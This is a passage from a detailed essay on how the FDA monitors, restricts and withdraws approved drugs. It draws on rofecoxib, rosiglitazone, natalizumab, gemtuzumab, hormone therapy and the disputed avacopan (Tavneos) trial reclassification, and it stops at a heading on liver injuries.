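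Merck rejected the team's conclusion. It disputed that it should have withdrawn rofecoxib earlier and said it had been vigilant in monitoring and disclosing the drug's cardiovascular safety, as Capper reported for swissinfo. Some evidence supported Merck. Bresalier and colleagues cite an earlier pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials, which found no significant excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Jüni and colleagues replied that Merck's analyses had combined heart attacks with other events that rofecoxib affected less, and had included events that no independent committee had checked. In their own data, the relative risk was 3.9 in trials with such a committee and 0.8 in trials without one.

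A comparison with placebo alone could have settled the matter, and Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues published one in 2009. They pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials, some unpublished, with 20,152 participants in total (Medical Xpress, 2009). Merck had completed 21 of these trials by December 2000. HealthDay reported that the pooled data showed a trend toward higher risk by that month, and that the increase became statistically significant (P = .05) in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The estimated increase was 39 percent by April 2002, when the label changed, and 43 percent by September 2004.

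Everyone on Ross's team had consulted for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check their analytical choices but doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. A more important problem is that recalculating a pooled result after every trial gives it many chances to cross the significance threshold by luck, so the first crossing is weaker evidence than a single planned test with the same P value. But the estimate held up as more trials were added, which a lucky result often doesn't.

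When the evidence became sufficient depends on which action the FDA would have taken. By mid-2001 there was more than enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to test the heart risk. Withdrawal would have been more debatable then, because rofecoxib spared some patients from bleeding ulcers and no placebo-controlled trial had yet shown the risk as clearly as APPROVe later did. By 2002 several studies had undercut the naproxen explanation, and the case for continuing to sell the drug to people at low risk of ulcers had become weak.

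### What Merck knew and others didn't

Ross's team could do its analysis only because lawsuits had forced the release of the data, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. Merck could have pooled these trials in 2001, but an outside scientist could not have, because the results of some were unavailable.

The published account of VIGOR was also incomplete. In December 2005, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors had known about them since 2001 but had assumed that they came to light too late for publication. A subpoenaed memo dated July 5, 2000, showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before it was published. The authors had two opportunities to revise the manuscript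 in that time.

With the three heart attacks included, the count rose from 17 to 20 in the rofecoxib group and stayed at 4 in the naproxen group, so the relative risk rose from 4.25 to 5.00. That change was modest. More importantly, all three heart attacks were in patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, the group in which the paper had reported no significant difference between the drugs. The count in that group rose from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The difference still fell just short of significance, but a threefold ratio is concerning even for low-risk patients. Curfman and colleagues said the paper's contrast between these patients and those who did have a medical reason to take aspirin was misleading.

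They also learned from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The trial's authors later defended omitting the three heart attacks by saying that these had occurred after a cut-off date for cardiovascular events. Even if they had set that date in good faith, they could have mentioned the three heart attacks in a sentence.

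A more serious example comes from the placebo-controlled trials in which Merck tested whether rofecoxib could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal described internal company documents on two of these trials. By April 2001 Merck's own statisticians had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, a roughly threefold difference that was unlikely to be due to chance. Merck did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA. Its safety report that July concentrated on deaths during treatment, which made the difference look much smaller.

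Total deaths include deaths from every cause, so these figures alone don't show that rofecoxib killed patients through heart attacks. But Merck was telling doctors at the time that naproxen's protective effect explained the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR, and that explanation could not apply to a comparison with placebo. When the FDA agreed to the new label in 2002, it accepted Alzheimer's data as reassurance about heart risk without having seen an analysis that would have raised obvious questions.

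Outside researchers did best when they had access to the FDA's own files. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis of unpublished VIGOR data from the agency that found a significant increase in serious clotting events. Jüni and colleagues said that their work would have been impossible without the FDA's public records.

### How many people rofecoxib harmed

The best-known estimate is Graham's. After VIGOR, he worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organization in California, to study heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths among people who took painkillers. Users of high-dose rofecoxib had about 3.7 times the risk of users of celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, and users of lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. From this study he first estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. He told the Senate that this figure was extremely conservative and that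 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic, with perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the cases fatal.

For the higher range, Graham took the relative risks from Merck's trials instead of the Kaiser data, using 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for lower doses from APPROVe. The calculation multiplies the years that patients spent on the drug by the normal rate of heart attacks, and then by the relative risk minus one. Pharmacies filled about 107 million US prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6 percent of them for the high dose. The normal rate was between 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, in a trial of arthritis patients, and 12.4, among people on Medicaid in Tennessee.

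His totals imply roughly 7.3 million patient-years of use. At the lower background rate, the 6 million or so patient-years at ordinary doses would yield about 47,500 extra cases, and the 1.3 million at the high dose about 41,000. Nearly half of the lower estimate depends on the high-dose relative risk of 5, which comes from 24 heart attacks in a comparison with naproxen and has a confidence interval from 1.7 to 20. With a relative risk of 3, the total would drop to about 68,000. It would drop much further if rofecoxib did no harm in the first 18 months, because few people took the drug for that long, but the final APPROVe analysis makes such a delay unlikely. The estimate is best read as tens of thousands of cases, quite possibly more than 100,000, without much confidence in the exact endpoints.

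The Kaiser study had weaknesses too. Only ten of the patients who had heart attacks or died suddenly had been taking high-dose rofecoxib. The comparison with celecoxib was also hard to interpret, as VIGOR had been, because the comparison drug might itself have affected cardiovascular risk. A later trial found that celecoxib raised that risk compared with placebo. If it did so in ordinary users too, the Kaiser study would have understated the danger of rofecoxib.

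Graham's superiors disputed his account of how the FDA had treated this work. He said they had pressured him to change his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose, and had threatened to keep him from presenting the study at a conference in August 2004. Kweder testified that FDA scientists had raised ordinary questions about his design and statistics, that the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days, and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Lester Crawford, who was running the FDA, issued a statement that mentioned the agency's review procedures for papers by its scientists, according to HealthDay (2004). These responses did not address the estimate.

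Graham also objected to the standard of proof. He said the FDA would not act against a drug until it was 95 percent certain of the harm. That standard protects patients when the agency is deciding whether a drug works, but it keeps a drug on the market when the question is whether the drug is harmful. Graham overstated the point slightly, because a result at the 5 percent significance level doesn't mean that a drug has a 95 percent chance of being dangerous. But the burden of proof did fall on the people who suspected rofecoxib was harmful, and between 2000 and 2004 Merck could keep selling the drug while they tried to prove it.

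## Label changes, restricted use and drugs that returned

### The powers Congress granted in 2007

The FDA got most of its current powers over marketed drugs from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which Congress passed largely because of rofecoxib. Before then, the agency could require a study after approval only in special cases, such as accelerated approvals and postponed trials in children, and otherwise needed the sponsor's agreement. The Act let it require studies, order label changes and impose a REMS on a drug already on sale.

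Once a drug is on the market, the usual trigger for all three powers is "new safety information", which means anything the FDA has learned since approval about a serious risk. A risk is serious if it involves death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or an event that doctors would have to treat to prevent one of these. The information can come from trials, adverse event reports, health records or published research. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a new analysis of existing data also counts, so a pooled analysis of old trials, like the ones Jüni's and Ross's teams did for rofecoxib, could be enough. Since 2018 the FDA has also been able to order a label change when a drug works less well than expected, though it generally intends to do so only if this creates a serious risk.

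The FDA's power to require studies took effect in March 2008. Its *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) lists three permitted purposes: to assess a known serious risk, to assess a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected one when the data suggest that it may exist. The agency can require an observational or laboratory study only if adverse event reports and its own surveillance system won't be enough, and a clinical trial only if such a study wouldn't be enough either. This order is sensible, but it also gives a sponsor grounds to argue against a trial it doesn't want to run.

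The FDA can specify the study's design and which patients it should include. The sponsor must supply a timetable, with dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report, and must report on its progress. The sponsor can appeal the requirement through the agency's ordinary dispute process. Missing a date is a violation unless the sponsor shows "good cause", and the FDA decides what qualifies. With this power, the agency could have demanded the large trial of rofecoxib's heart risk that nobody ran.

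Label changes follow a stricter timetable. The FDA sends the sponsor a letter with the proposed wording, and the sponsor has 30 days to submit a revised label or explain in writing why no change is needed. If the two disagree, they have up to 30 days to discuss the change. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the sponsor has 15 days to comply or 5 days to appeal. Without an appeal, a sponsor that resists at every step must submit the new label within about 90 days of the first letter. Merck and the FDA negotiated over rofecoxib's label for 14 months.

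However, the limits constrain the sponsor more than the FDA, which can extend the discussion whenever it thinks 30 days won't be enough. The FDA expects to issue orders only rarely and publishes all of them. But it treats the first letter as confidential when only one application is involved, so outsiders usually can't tell how much a sponsor weakened the wording in negotiations.

A REMS has a higher threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA must determine that the drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without one. A mild REMS might be a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. A strict one may allow only certified doctors to prescribe the drug or only certified pharmacies to dispense it, confine it to hospitals, require a laboratory test before each prescription, or enroll every patient in a registry. The FDA can add these stricter controls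 to a drug on the market only if it would otherwise withdraw the drug and the milder measures aren't sufficient. Restricted use is therefore a legal alternative to withdrawal, though the restrictions must not unduly burden patients' access.

The sponsor has 120 days to propose a REMS, unless the FDA sets another reasonable deadline, and the agency has 180 days to act on the proposal. Together that is about ten months, a long time for a drug that might otherwise have to leave the market. The sponsor can take a dispute about particular elements of the REMS to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, whose members are all federal employees, but it can't use this process to contest the decision to require a REMS. The board hears the case at one of its next two regular meetings and makes a recommendation within 5 days, and the FDA normally decides within another 7. The sponsor must assess whether the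 program is meeting its goals after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. Either side can propose loosening or tightening the REMS at any time.

Congress set the same fines for violating requirements under any of the three powers, at up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If a violation continues for more than 30 days after the FDA gives notice, the fine can double every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. Even at the maximum rate, a sponsor would have to defy the agency for about a year to reach the $10 million limit. More seriously, the sponsor can't lawfully ship the drug while in violation, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product. But as with the threat to withdraw rofecoxib, a sponsor may doubt that the FDA would cut off a useful drug over a late study.

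The evidence that the Act made the FDA respond sooner is weak. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 164 drugs approved before the new powers took effect with 396 approved afterwards. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken a safety action on 20.7 percent of the earlier group and 14.4 percent of the later one, a difference that chance could explain. The time to the first action didn't differ significantly either. Among the 91 drugs that did have an action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This drop is encouraging, but it excludes drugs whose problems took longer to emerge and drugs the FDA never acted on.

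### Whether sponsors finish the required studies

According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024, sponsors had 1,636 required studies open that September, and 70 percent were on schedule. For studies required under the 2007 safety power, the figure was 75 percent (667 of 885). But studies whose start date hasn't arrived also count as on schedule, and half of the 667 safety studies had not begun.

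Following the studies from a single year is more informative. The FDA set 316 requirements in fiscal 2018. Six to seven years later, sponsors had fulfilled 35 percent of them and were behind schedule on 24 percent. The agency had released sponsors from another 20 percent, which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful or when the sponsor has given up the approval. Some of those releases were probably reasonable, but when a study can't enroll patients because the drug is already widely used, the original question remains unanswered.

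This dispute over counting is old. RAPS's *FDA disputes article* describes an earlier analysis in which sponsors had completed 54 percent of post-approval studies after five to six years and had not started 20 percent. FDA officials objected that the analysis mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays, and they said that 88 percent of requirements were on schedule in 2015. The 54 and 88 percent figures could both be correct, since the first counts completed studies and the second counts requirements that were on schedule. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School said that whether a study counts as late depends on the timeline that the FDA and the sponsor first negotiated. A sponsor that obtains ten years for a five-year study can therefore take twice as long as it needs and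 still be counted as on time.

Recent research gives a more favorable picture. Al-Faruque (July 2026), in *Study*, reported on an analysis by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues of 88 trials that sponsors were due to run for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Sponsors had completed 76 (86 percent) by the end of 2023. But the FDA sets about 300 requirements a year, so these 88 trials are a small and probably unrepresentative group. Sponsors had published the results of 94 percent of the completed efficacy trials but only 75 percent of the safety trials. An unpublished safety trial may still inform the FDA, but it is of little use to doctors or to outsiders who want to check the agency's judgment.

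### Whether warnings change prescribing

The FDA has used boxed warnings since 1979. Doctors still decide whether to prescribe the drug, and they may not read the warning or may think the drug is still worth the risk. Research on whether boxed warnings reduce prescribing has produced mixed results.

Montelukast, an asthma drug, received a boxed warning about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts in March 2020, more than a decade after the FDA's first safety alerts about these effects. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) examined insurance claims for roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. The warning reduced that number by 1.7, or nearly 30 percent. But the share of all patients taking the drug fell by only about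 5 percent over more than two years, so most existing users evidently stayed on it.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the same month complicates the result, although use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising. The gap between new and existing users is plausible, because a patient who has taken montelukast for years without trouble has less reason to worry than one choosing a first treatment. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* notes the same pattern in earlier research on safety advisories.

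*Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* (Jia, Flory and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics that can damage tendons and nerves. In 2016 the FDA warned doctors not to use them for certain minor infections if other treatments were available. Prescriptions for older adults had been falling, but the study found that the trend after 2016 was no better than for macrolides, a comparable group of antibiotics without a new warning. Hospitals and clinics were trying to reduce antibiotic use generally, so without a comparison group the decline could easily have looked like an effect of the FDA's warning. But the data didn't include the reasons for the prescriptions. If doctors stopped prescribing fluoroquinolones for sinusitis but not for pneumonia, as the FDA wanted, the change could have been too small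 to see in the totals.

A warning can also do harm if it turns out to be wrong. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about psychiatric effects on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. It removed the warning in 2016, after a trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in these effects. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that use in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, had dropped by 38 percent. The FDA had reason to be cautious in 2009, but some smokers who could have quit with varenicline presumably kept smoking, and some may have died of lung cancer or heart disease as a result.

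### Rosiglitazone: a restriction relaxed

GlaxoSmithKline's rosiglitazone (Avandia) went on sale in 1999 because it lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The main reason to lower blood sugar is to prevent complications, including heart disease, but early trials showed more cardiovascular problems with the drug than with placebo. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that European regulators responded in 2000 by asking for a long-term trial, later known as RECORD, of the drug's effect on the heart.

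In May 2007, before RECORD had finished, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 rosiglitazone trials. The odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with the drug than with the comparison treatments (confidence interval 3 to 98 percent). In a second analysis that year, of four trials with 14,291 patients, the estimate for heart attacks was nearly identical and the risk of heart failure was twice as high, but there was no increase in cardiovascular deaths. In July an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, though nearly all its members wanted the drug to stay on the market. The FDA added a boxed warning.

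The later RECORD trial, however, found almost equal rates of cardiovascular death or hospital admission with and without rosiglitazone. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients to take either two older diabetes drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea, or rosiglitazone with one of them. After an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio was 0.99, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. For heart attacks alone, it was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63.

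The trial didn't settle the matter, partly because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. That knowledge could influence which chest pains led to a hospital admission or which records reached the committee that classified events. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined the case files and reported errors that he believed favored rosiglitazone. At a second advisory meeting, in July 2010, 12 of the 33 members voted for withdrawal and 10 for tighter restrictions. That September the FDA imposed a strict REMS. New patients could get rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided against taking the related drug pioglitazone. European regulators suspended rosiglitazone.

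At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute then re-examined the RECORD data. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* says that this re-examination confirmed the original findings. The rosiglitazone group had fewer strokes and cardiovascular deaths and somewhat more heart attacks, but none of these differences was significant, according to MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions*. In November 2013 the FDA removed most of the restrictions, saying that the data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, according to *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) from the American College of Cardiology. The FDA ended the REMS two years later.

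The FDA's wording was apt, because RECORD neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out. The 43 percent increase from the meta-analysis lies well inside RECORD's confidence interval for heart attacks. Duke could correct the original investigators' errors in classifying events, but it couldn't blind the trial after the fact or recover events that nobody had recorded. Still, RECORD found no increase in deaths over five years, which made the 2010 restrictions hard to justify. The drug kept its boxed warning about heart failure, for which the evidence was much stronger.

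Relaxing the restrictions did little to bring the drug back into use. By then most people considered the decision moot, as the title of AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot* indicates. GlaxoSmithKline welcomed the decision but didn't say whether it would market the drug in the United States again. Doctors had switched their patients to other treatments and had little reason to switch them back. In 2010 the FDA had halted TIDE, a trial that would have compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone and placebo, because it no longer considered the trial ethical. Halting it was understandable, but it left the agency to re-examine an old, disputed trial instead of getting results from a new one.

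### Natalizumab and gemtuzumab ozogamicin: a return on new terms

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of trial data. Three months later the companies suspended sales because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Both had been taking another drug that acts on the immune system. Investigators soon identified a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease whose death doctors had first attributed to a brain tumor.

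PML almost never occurs in people with multiple sclerosis who aren't taking such drugs, so three cases were enough to establish the danger, but the size of the risk was still unclear. Yousry and colleagues examined about 3,100 trial patients for signs of the infection and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that they had found no further confirmed cases. They estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, after an average of about 18 months of treatment. Over two years in the main trial, natalizumab reduced relapses by about two thirds and the risk of worsening disability by 42 percent. Many patients told the FDA's advisers that they would accept the risk.

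The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market in June 2006, for use on its own and generally for patients whom other drugs hadn't helped. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to enroll in a program called TOUCH, and doctors had to check regularly for symptoms of PML. After the 2007 Act, TOUCH became a REMS.

TOUCH ensured that patients knew about the danger and that cases were reported, though it could not prevent PML. This mattered because the risk turned out to be higher than first estimated. In 2012 Bloomgren and colleagues reported in the same journal that 212 of about 99,600 treated patients had developed PML, or 2.1 per 1,000. The risk was below 0.1 per 1,000 in patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, but about 11 per 1,000 in patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for more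 than two years. A blood test could now identify the patients in most danger. Nobody could have discovered this if natalizumab had stayed off the market, though some patients died of PML while the evidence accumulated.

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin, sold as Mylotarg, came back to the market because investigators changed how doctors gave it. The drug links an antibody that attaches to leukemia cells with a poison that kills them. In 2000 it received accelerated approval for older patients whose acute myeloid leukemia had returned, at two doses of 9 milligrams per square meter of body surface, two weeks apart. The confirmatory trial tested a single dose of 6 milligrams per square meter together with chemotherapy in younger, newly diagnosed patients. The drug didn't improve survival, and 5.7 percent of the patients who received it died of side effects during the first phase of treatment, compared with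 1.4 percent of the others. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010 at the FDA's request.

To limit side effects, the investigators in that trial gave the gemtuzumab group less of one chemotherapy drug, daunorubicin, than the control group received. The poor result could therefore have come partly from weaker chemotherapy.

By 2010 a French academic group was testing a different schedule, three doses of 3 milligrams within a week, in newly diagnosed patients aged 50 to 70. Smaller doses put less poison into the blood at once, and repeating them hits leukemia cells that have had time to display new targets for the antibody. The median time until treatment failed, the disease returned or the patient died was 17.3 months with gemtuzumab and 9.5 months without it. Overall survival was also longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA approved the drug again in September 2017,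 with a boxed warning about liver damage. American patients had been without it for seven years, and it might never have returned if the French trial had not been under way when Pfizer withdrew it.

### Menopausal hormone therapy: an old warning reinterpreted

In November 2025 the FDA announced it would remove most of the boxed warnings from hormone treatments for menopause. It had put the warnings on all estrogen products in 2003, after the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial of estrogen combined with a progestin in 16,608 women. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about 8 extra breast cancers, 8 extra strokes and 7 extra cases of coronary heart disease, and 5 fewer hip fractures. Many women stopped taking hormones or never started.

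The case for changing the warning had some merit. The women in the trial were 63 on average, more than a decade older than most women who want help with hot flashes, and later analyses suggested that the heart risk was lower in those who started treatment earlier. The warning also covered low-dose vaginal estrogen, very little of which reaches the bloodstream, and many gynecologists had for years wanted the FDA to remove it from those products. The agency's plan kept the boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body, and kept information about other risks elsewhere on the label.

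Critics objected more to the decision on pills and patches, and to how the FDA had reached it. The agency had relied on a July panel of invited experts instead of a formal advisory committee, and many of the panelists already favored hormone therapy. When it announced the change, the government also said that starting treatment early might reduce cardiovascular disease by up to 50 percent and Alzheimer's disease by 35 percent. Such claims depend heavily on observational studies and small groups of patients. Women who choose hormone therapy tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't. The same bias had earlier led doctors to expect that hormone therapy would protect against heart disease, but the Women's Health Initiative found no protection.

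There is evidence that the heart risk is lower in younger women, but the breast cancer risk of combined treatment persisted in long-term follow-up. An extra 8 cases per 10,000 women a year may be an acceptable risk for relief from severe symptoms, and a boxed warning may make patients overestimate it. Those are reasons to present the risk more accurately, but they don't justify promising large benefits to the heart and brain. The FDA had new trial results when it readmitted gemtuzumab, and an independent review of the data when it relaxed the rules on rosiglitazone. For hormone pills and patches, it mostly reinterpreted evidence that had been available for years, which made an open, formal review more necessary.

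## How the FDA withdraws an ordinary approval

Label changes and REMS programs leave a drug's approval in place. To withdraw an approval against the sponsor's wishes, the FDA must use section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the sponsor contest the evidence first. The drug normally stays on sale in the meantime. Congress created a faster procedure for accelerated approvals, but most drugs have ordinary ones.

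### Grounds, hearing and appeal

Section 505(e) requires the FDA to withdraw an approval if it finds that the drug is unsafe when used as labeled, that the new and old evidence together do not show it to be safe, or that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking. The agency must also withdraw an approval if it finds that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact or that patent information is missing. It may withdraw an approval over poor records, inadequate manufacturing or a misleading label that the sponsor fails to correct.

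These findings require different proof. To find a drug unsafe, the FDA needs evidence of harm. To withdraw it for lack of effectiveness, the FDA only has to show that the evidence no longer meets the standard for approval, so a drug that works can fail if its trials were bad enough. Withdrawal for untrue statements doesn't depend on whether the drug works.

The process starts when the FDA publishes a notice of opportunity for a hearing. The sponsor has 30 days to request a hearing and normally 60 days to submit its evidence. If it does nothing, the FDA withdraws the approval. To get a hearing, the sponsor must present specific facts that raise a "genuine and substantial issue". Otherwise, the Commissioner can rule against it by summary judgment, without a hearing.

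The FDA needed this shortcut after 1962, when Congress first required proof that drugs work and the agency had to reassess thousands it had approved on safety alone. It judged about a thousand products ineffective and could hardly have held a hearing on each. The Supreme Court accepted summary judgment in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* in 1973, but the courts have limited it since. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Vanda Pharmaceuticals after the FDA refused it a hearing on a new use for a sleep drug. If qualified experts on both sides give reasons for their conflicting views, the FDA can't simply prefer its own. A sponsor that can afford good experts therefore has a strong chance of getting a hearing.

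A formal hearing resembles a trial, in which the FDA center that proposed the withdrawal argues for it, the sponsor argues against it, and witnesses are cross-examined. The sponsor can instead ask for a hearing before an advisory committee. The Commissioner makes the final decision, and the sponsor then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. An appeal doesn't keep the drug on the market unless the court pauses the FDA's order.

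At the hearing, the sponsor has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. In safety cases, courts have required the FDA to first present new evidence that raises serious questions about safety. The burden of proof then shifts to the sponsor. Formally, these rules favor the FDA, but a sponsor that will probably lose can still gain years of sales by contesting the case.

A contested withdrawal can take years, as happened with an animal drug, which the FDA regulates under a similar provision. In October 2000 the agency proposed to withdraw approval for the use of two related antibiotics in poultry, because they bred resistant bacteria that could infect people. Abbott soon gave up its approval for one of them, sarafloxacin. Bayer contested the withdrawal of the other, enrofloxacin, and kept selling it until the Commissioner's order took effect in September 2005.

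### The imminent hazard power

The health secretary can avoid this wait by declaring that a drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health". This suspends the approval immediately, and the sponsor gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary can't delegate this decision to anyone, including the FDA. Under the agency's regulations, the danger must be too serious to allow it to continue while a hearing takes place.

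A secretary has used this power against a human drug only once. Phenformin, a diabetes pill, could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The FDA began ordinary proceedings in May 1977. In July, Secretary Joseph Califano suspended the approval but allowed about three months for doctors to move patients to other treatments. The ordinary proceedings ended in November 1978, so the suspension took phenformin off the general market about a year earlier than they would have.

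Califano declined to use the power against propoxyphene, a painkiller that was dangerous in overdose. The drug remained on sale until 2010, when its manufacturer withdrew it at the FDA's request.

The secretary's emergency power suits a drug like phenformin, which caused a recognizable and often fatal injury and had safer substitutes. It's much harder to use against a drug that causes more heart attacks in a population that already has many. In 2001, the secretary would have had to declare rofecoxib an emergency based on one trial with no placebo group. The power is also a poor fit for a drug whose main fault is that nobody has shown it works.

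### Why most drugs leave at the sponsor's request

Since the formal process is slow and the emergency power is rarely usable, the FDA usually asks the sponsor to give up the approval. Under its regulations, the agency tells the sponsor that it considers a problem serious enough to remove the drug, and the sponsor can waive its right to a hearing and let the FDA withdraw the approval. Pfizer gave up gemtuzumab ozogamicin after such a request. Merck stopped selling rofecoxib before the FDA had asked.

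Sponsors often have good reasons to agree to withdraw a drug voluntarily. Once the FDA has said publicly that a drug is dangerous, many doctors stop prescribing it, and every further injury may bring a lawsuit in which the patient's lawyer can cite the warning. A hearing would also put the sponsor's internal documents and scientists under scrutiny. A sponsor that withdraws voluntarily avoids a formal finding against its drug and can say it acted out of caution. It may also want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application.

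When a sponsor agrees to withdraw a drug at the FDA's request, the agency saves years of work and the drug leaves the market sooner. However, the public learns less than it would from a hearing, because nobody has to test the evidence or explain in detail what went wrong. The sponsor may also refuse if the drug still sells well, doctors still want it and the company thinks it can defend the data.

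### Tavneos: nine patients in a trial of 331

Avacopan, which Amgen sells as Tavneos, treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. Most untreated patients die within a year. Standard treatment combines drugs that suppress the immune system with glucocorticoids (steroids such as prednisone). The long-term side effects of these steroids include infections, diabetes and brittle bones, and ChemoCentryx developed avacopan partly to reduce the need for them. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx in 2022 for $3.7 billion.

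The FDA approved avacopan in October 2021 based on one large trial, ADVOCATE. Its 331 patients took either avacopan or gradually decreasing doses of prednisone, and everyone also received an immune-suppressing drug. A patient was in remission if a standard score showed no active disease and the patient had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. An outside committee judged remission without knowing which drug each patient was taking. In 2016 the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that the trial had to show more patients in sustained remission at week 52 on avacopan than on prednisone.

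The agency gave its account of what happened next in an April 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026). On November 5, 2019, the research company running the trial locked the database and revealed to a few ChemoCentryx staff which patients had taken avacopan. The week-52 comparison failed, with a two-sided P value of 0.1025. The chief medical officer, Pirow Bekker, asked the head of biostatistics to check the result and wrote, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." The checks found no errors in the data or the analysis.

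The two men then searched the unblinded data for patients who had no active disease but whom the committee had judged not to be in remission. They picked nine, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. Before sending these cases back, they had a statistician check whether the trial would succeed if five of the avacopan patients were counted as successes, and it would. The committee's chair, who still didn't know which drug each patient had taken, reviewed the nine cases and changed exactly five avacopan patients to sustained remission. The company locked the database again on November 20, and the new P value was 0.0132.

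Five patients were only about 3 percent of the 166 in the avacopan group, but the original result was close enough to the threshold for them to decide the outcome. None of the three prednisone patients could have affected the week-52 comparison, because two had left the trial too early and the third had taken too much steroid.

In its July submission to the FDA, Amgen (2026) described all this as quality control. The trial's rules allowed steroids for conditions other than vasculitis, such as allergies, and the committee had counted other patients who took them for such conditions as being in remission. One case was a data-entry error. The trial's staff had also flagged four of the nine patients in October 2019, before anyone saw the results, but nobody had sent their cases for review. Amgen stressed that the underlying medical data never changed.

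The four flagged patients support Amgen's case less than the company suggests. Only two of them were among the five whose reclassification changed the result. Bekker had said before the unblinding that another of the five counted as a failure, and he reversed his view only afterwards.

More importantly, a set of corrections can mislead even if every one is right. Suppose a committee wrongly failed five avacopan patients and wrongly passed five others. If staff look only for the wrongful failures, they will make five accurate corrections and leave the drug looking better than it is. A blinded reviewer can't fix this, because the bias comes from which cases staff send for review. ChemoCentryx could have avoided it by asking for a fresh review of all 331 patients and telling the FDA about both results.

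ChemoCentryx never told the FDA about the first result. Even without knowing about it, the agency's primary reviewers recommended against approval, and its outside advisers voted only 10 to 8 that the benefits justified the risks. The division director recommended approval anyway, partly because patients needed alternatives and partly because of the week-52 result. According to the notice, he would not have done so if he had known about the original analysis.

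As with rofecoxib, a lawsuit exposed the problem. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx in 2021, and their expert described the reclassified patients in a report that their lawyers sent to the FDA in mid-2025. The agency questioned Amgen that July, and Amgen confirmed the main facts in August. The court ruled for ChemoCentryx the same month, without addressing the allegation that staff had manipulated the data. On January 16, 2026, the head of the FDA's drug center asked Amgen to give up the approval and waive a hearing. Amgen refused on January 28. The FDA issued its proposal on April 27 and formally published it three days later.

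### The liver injuries

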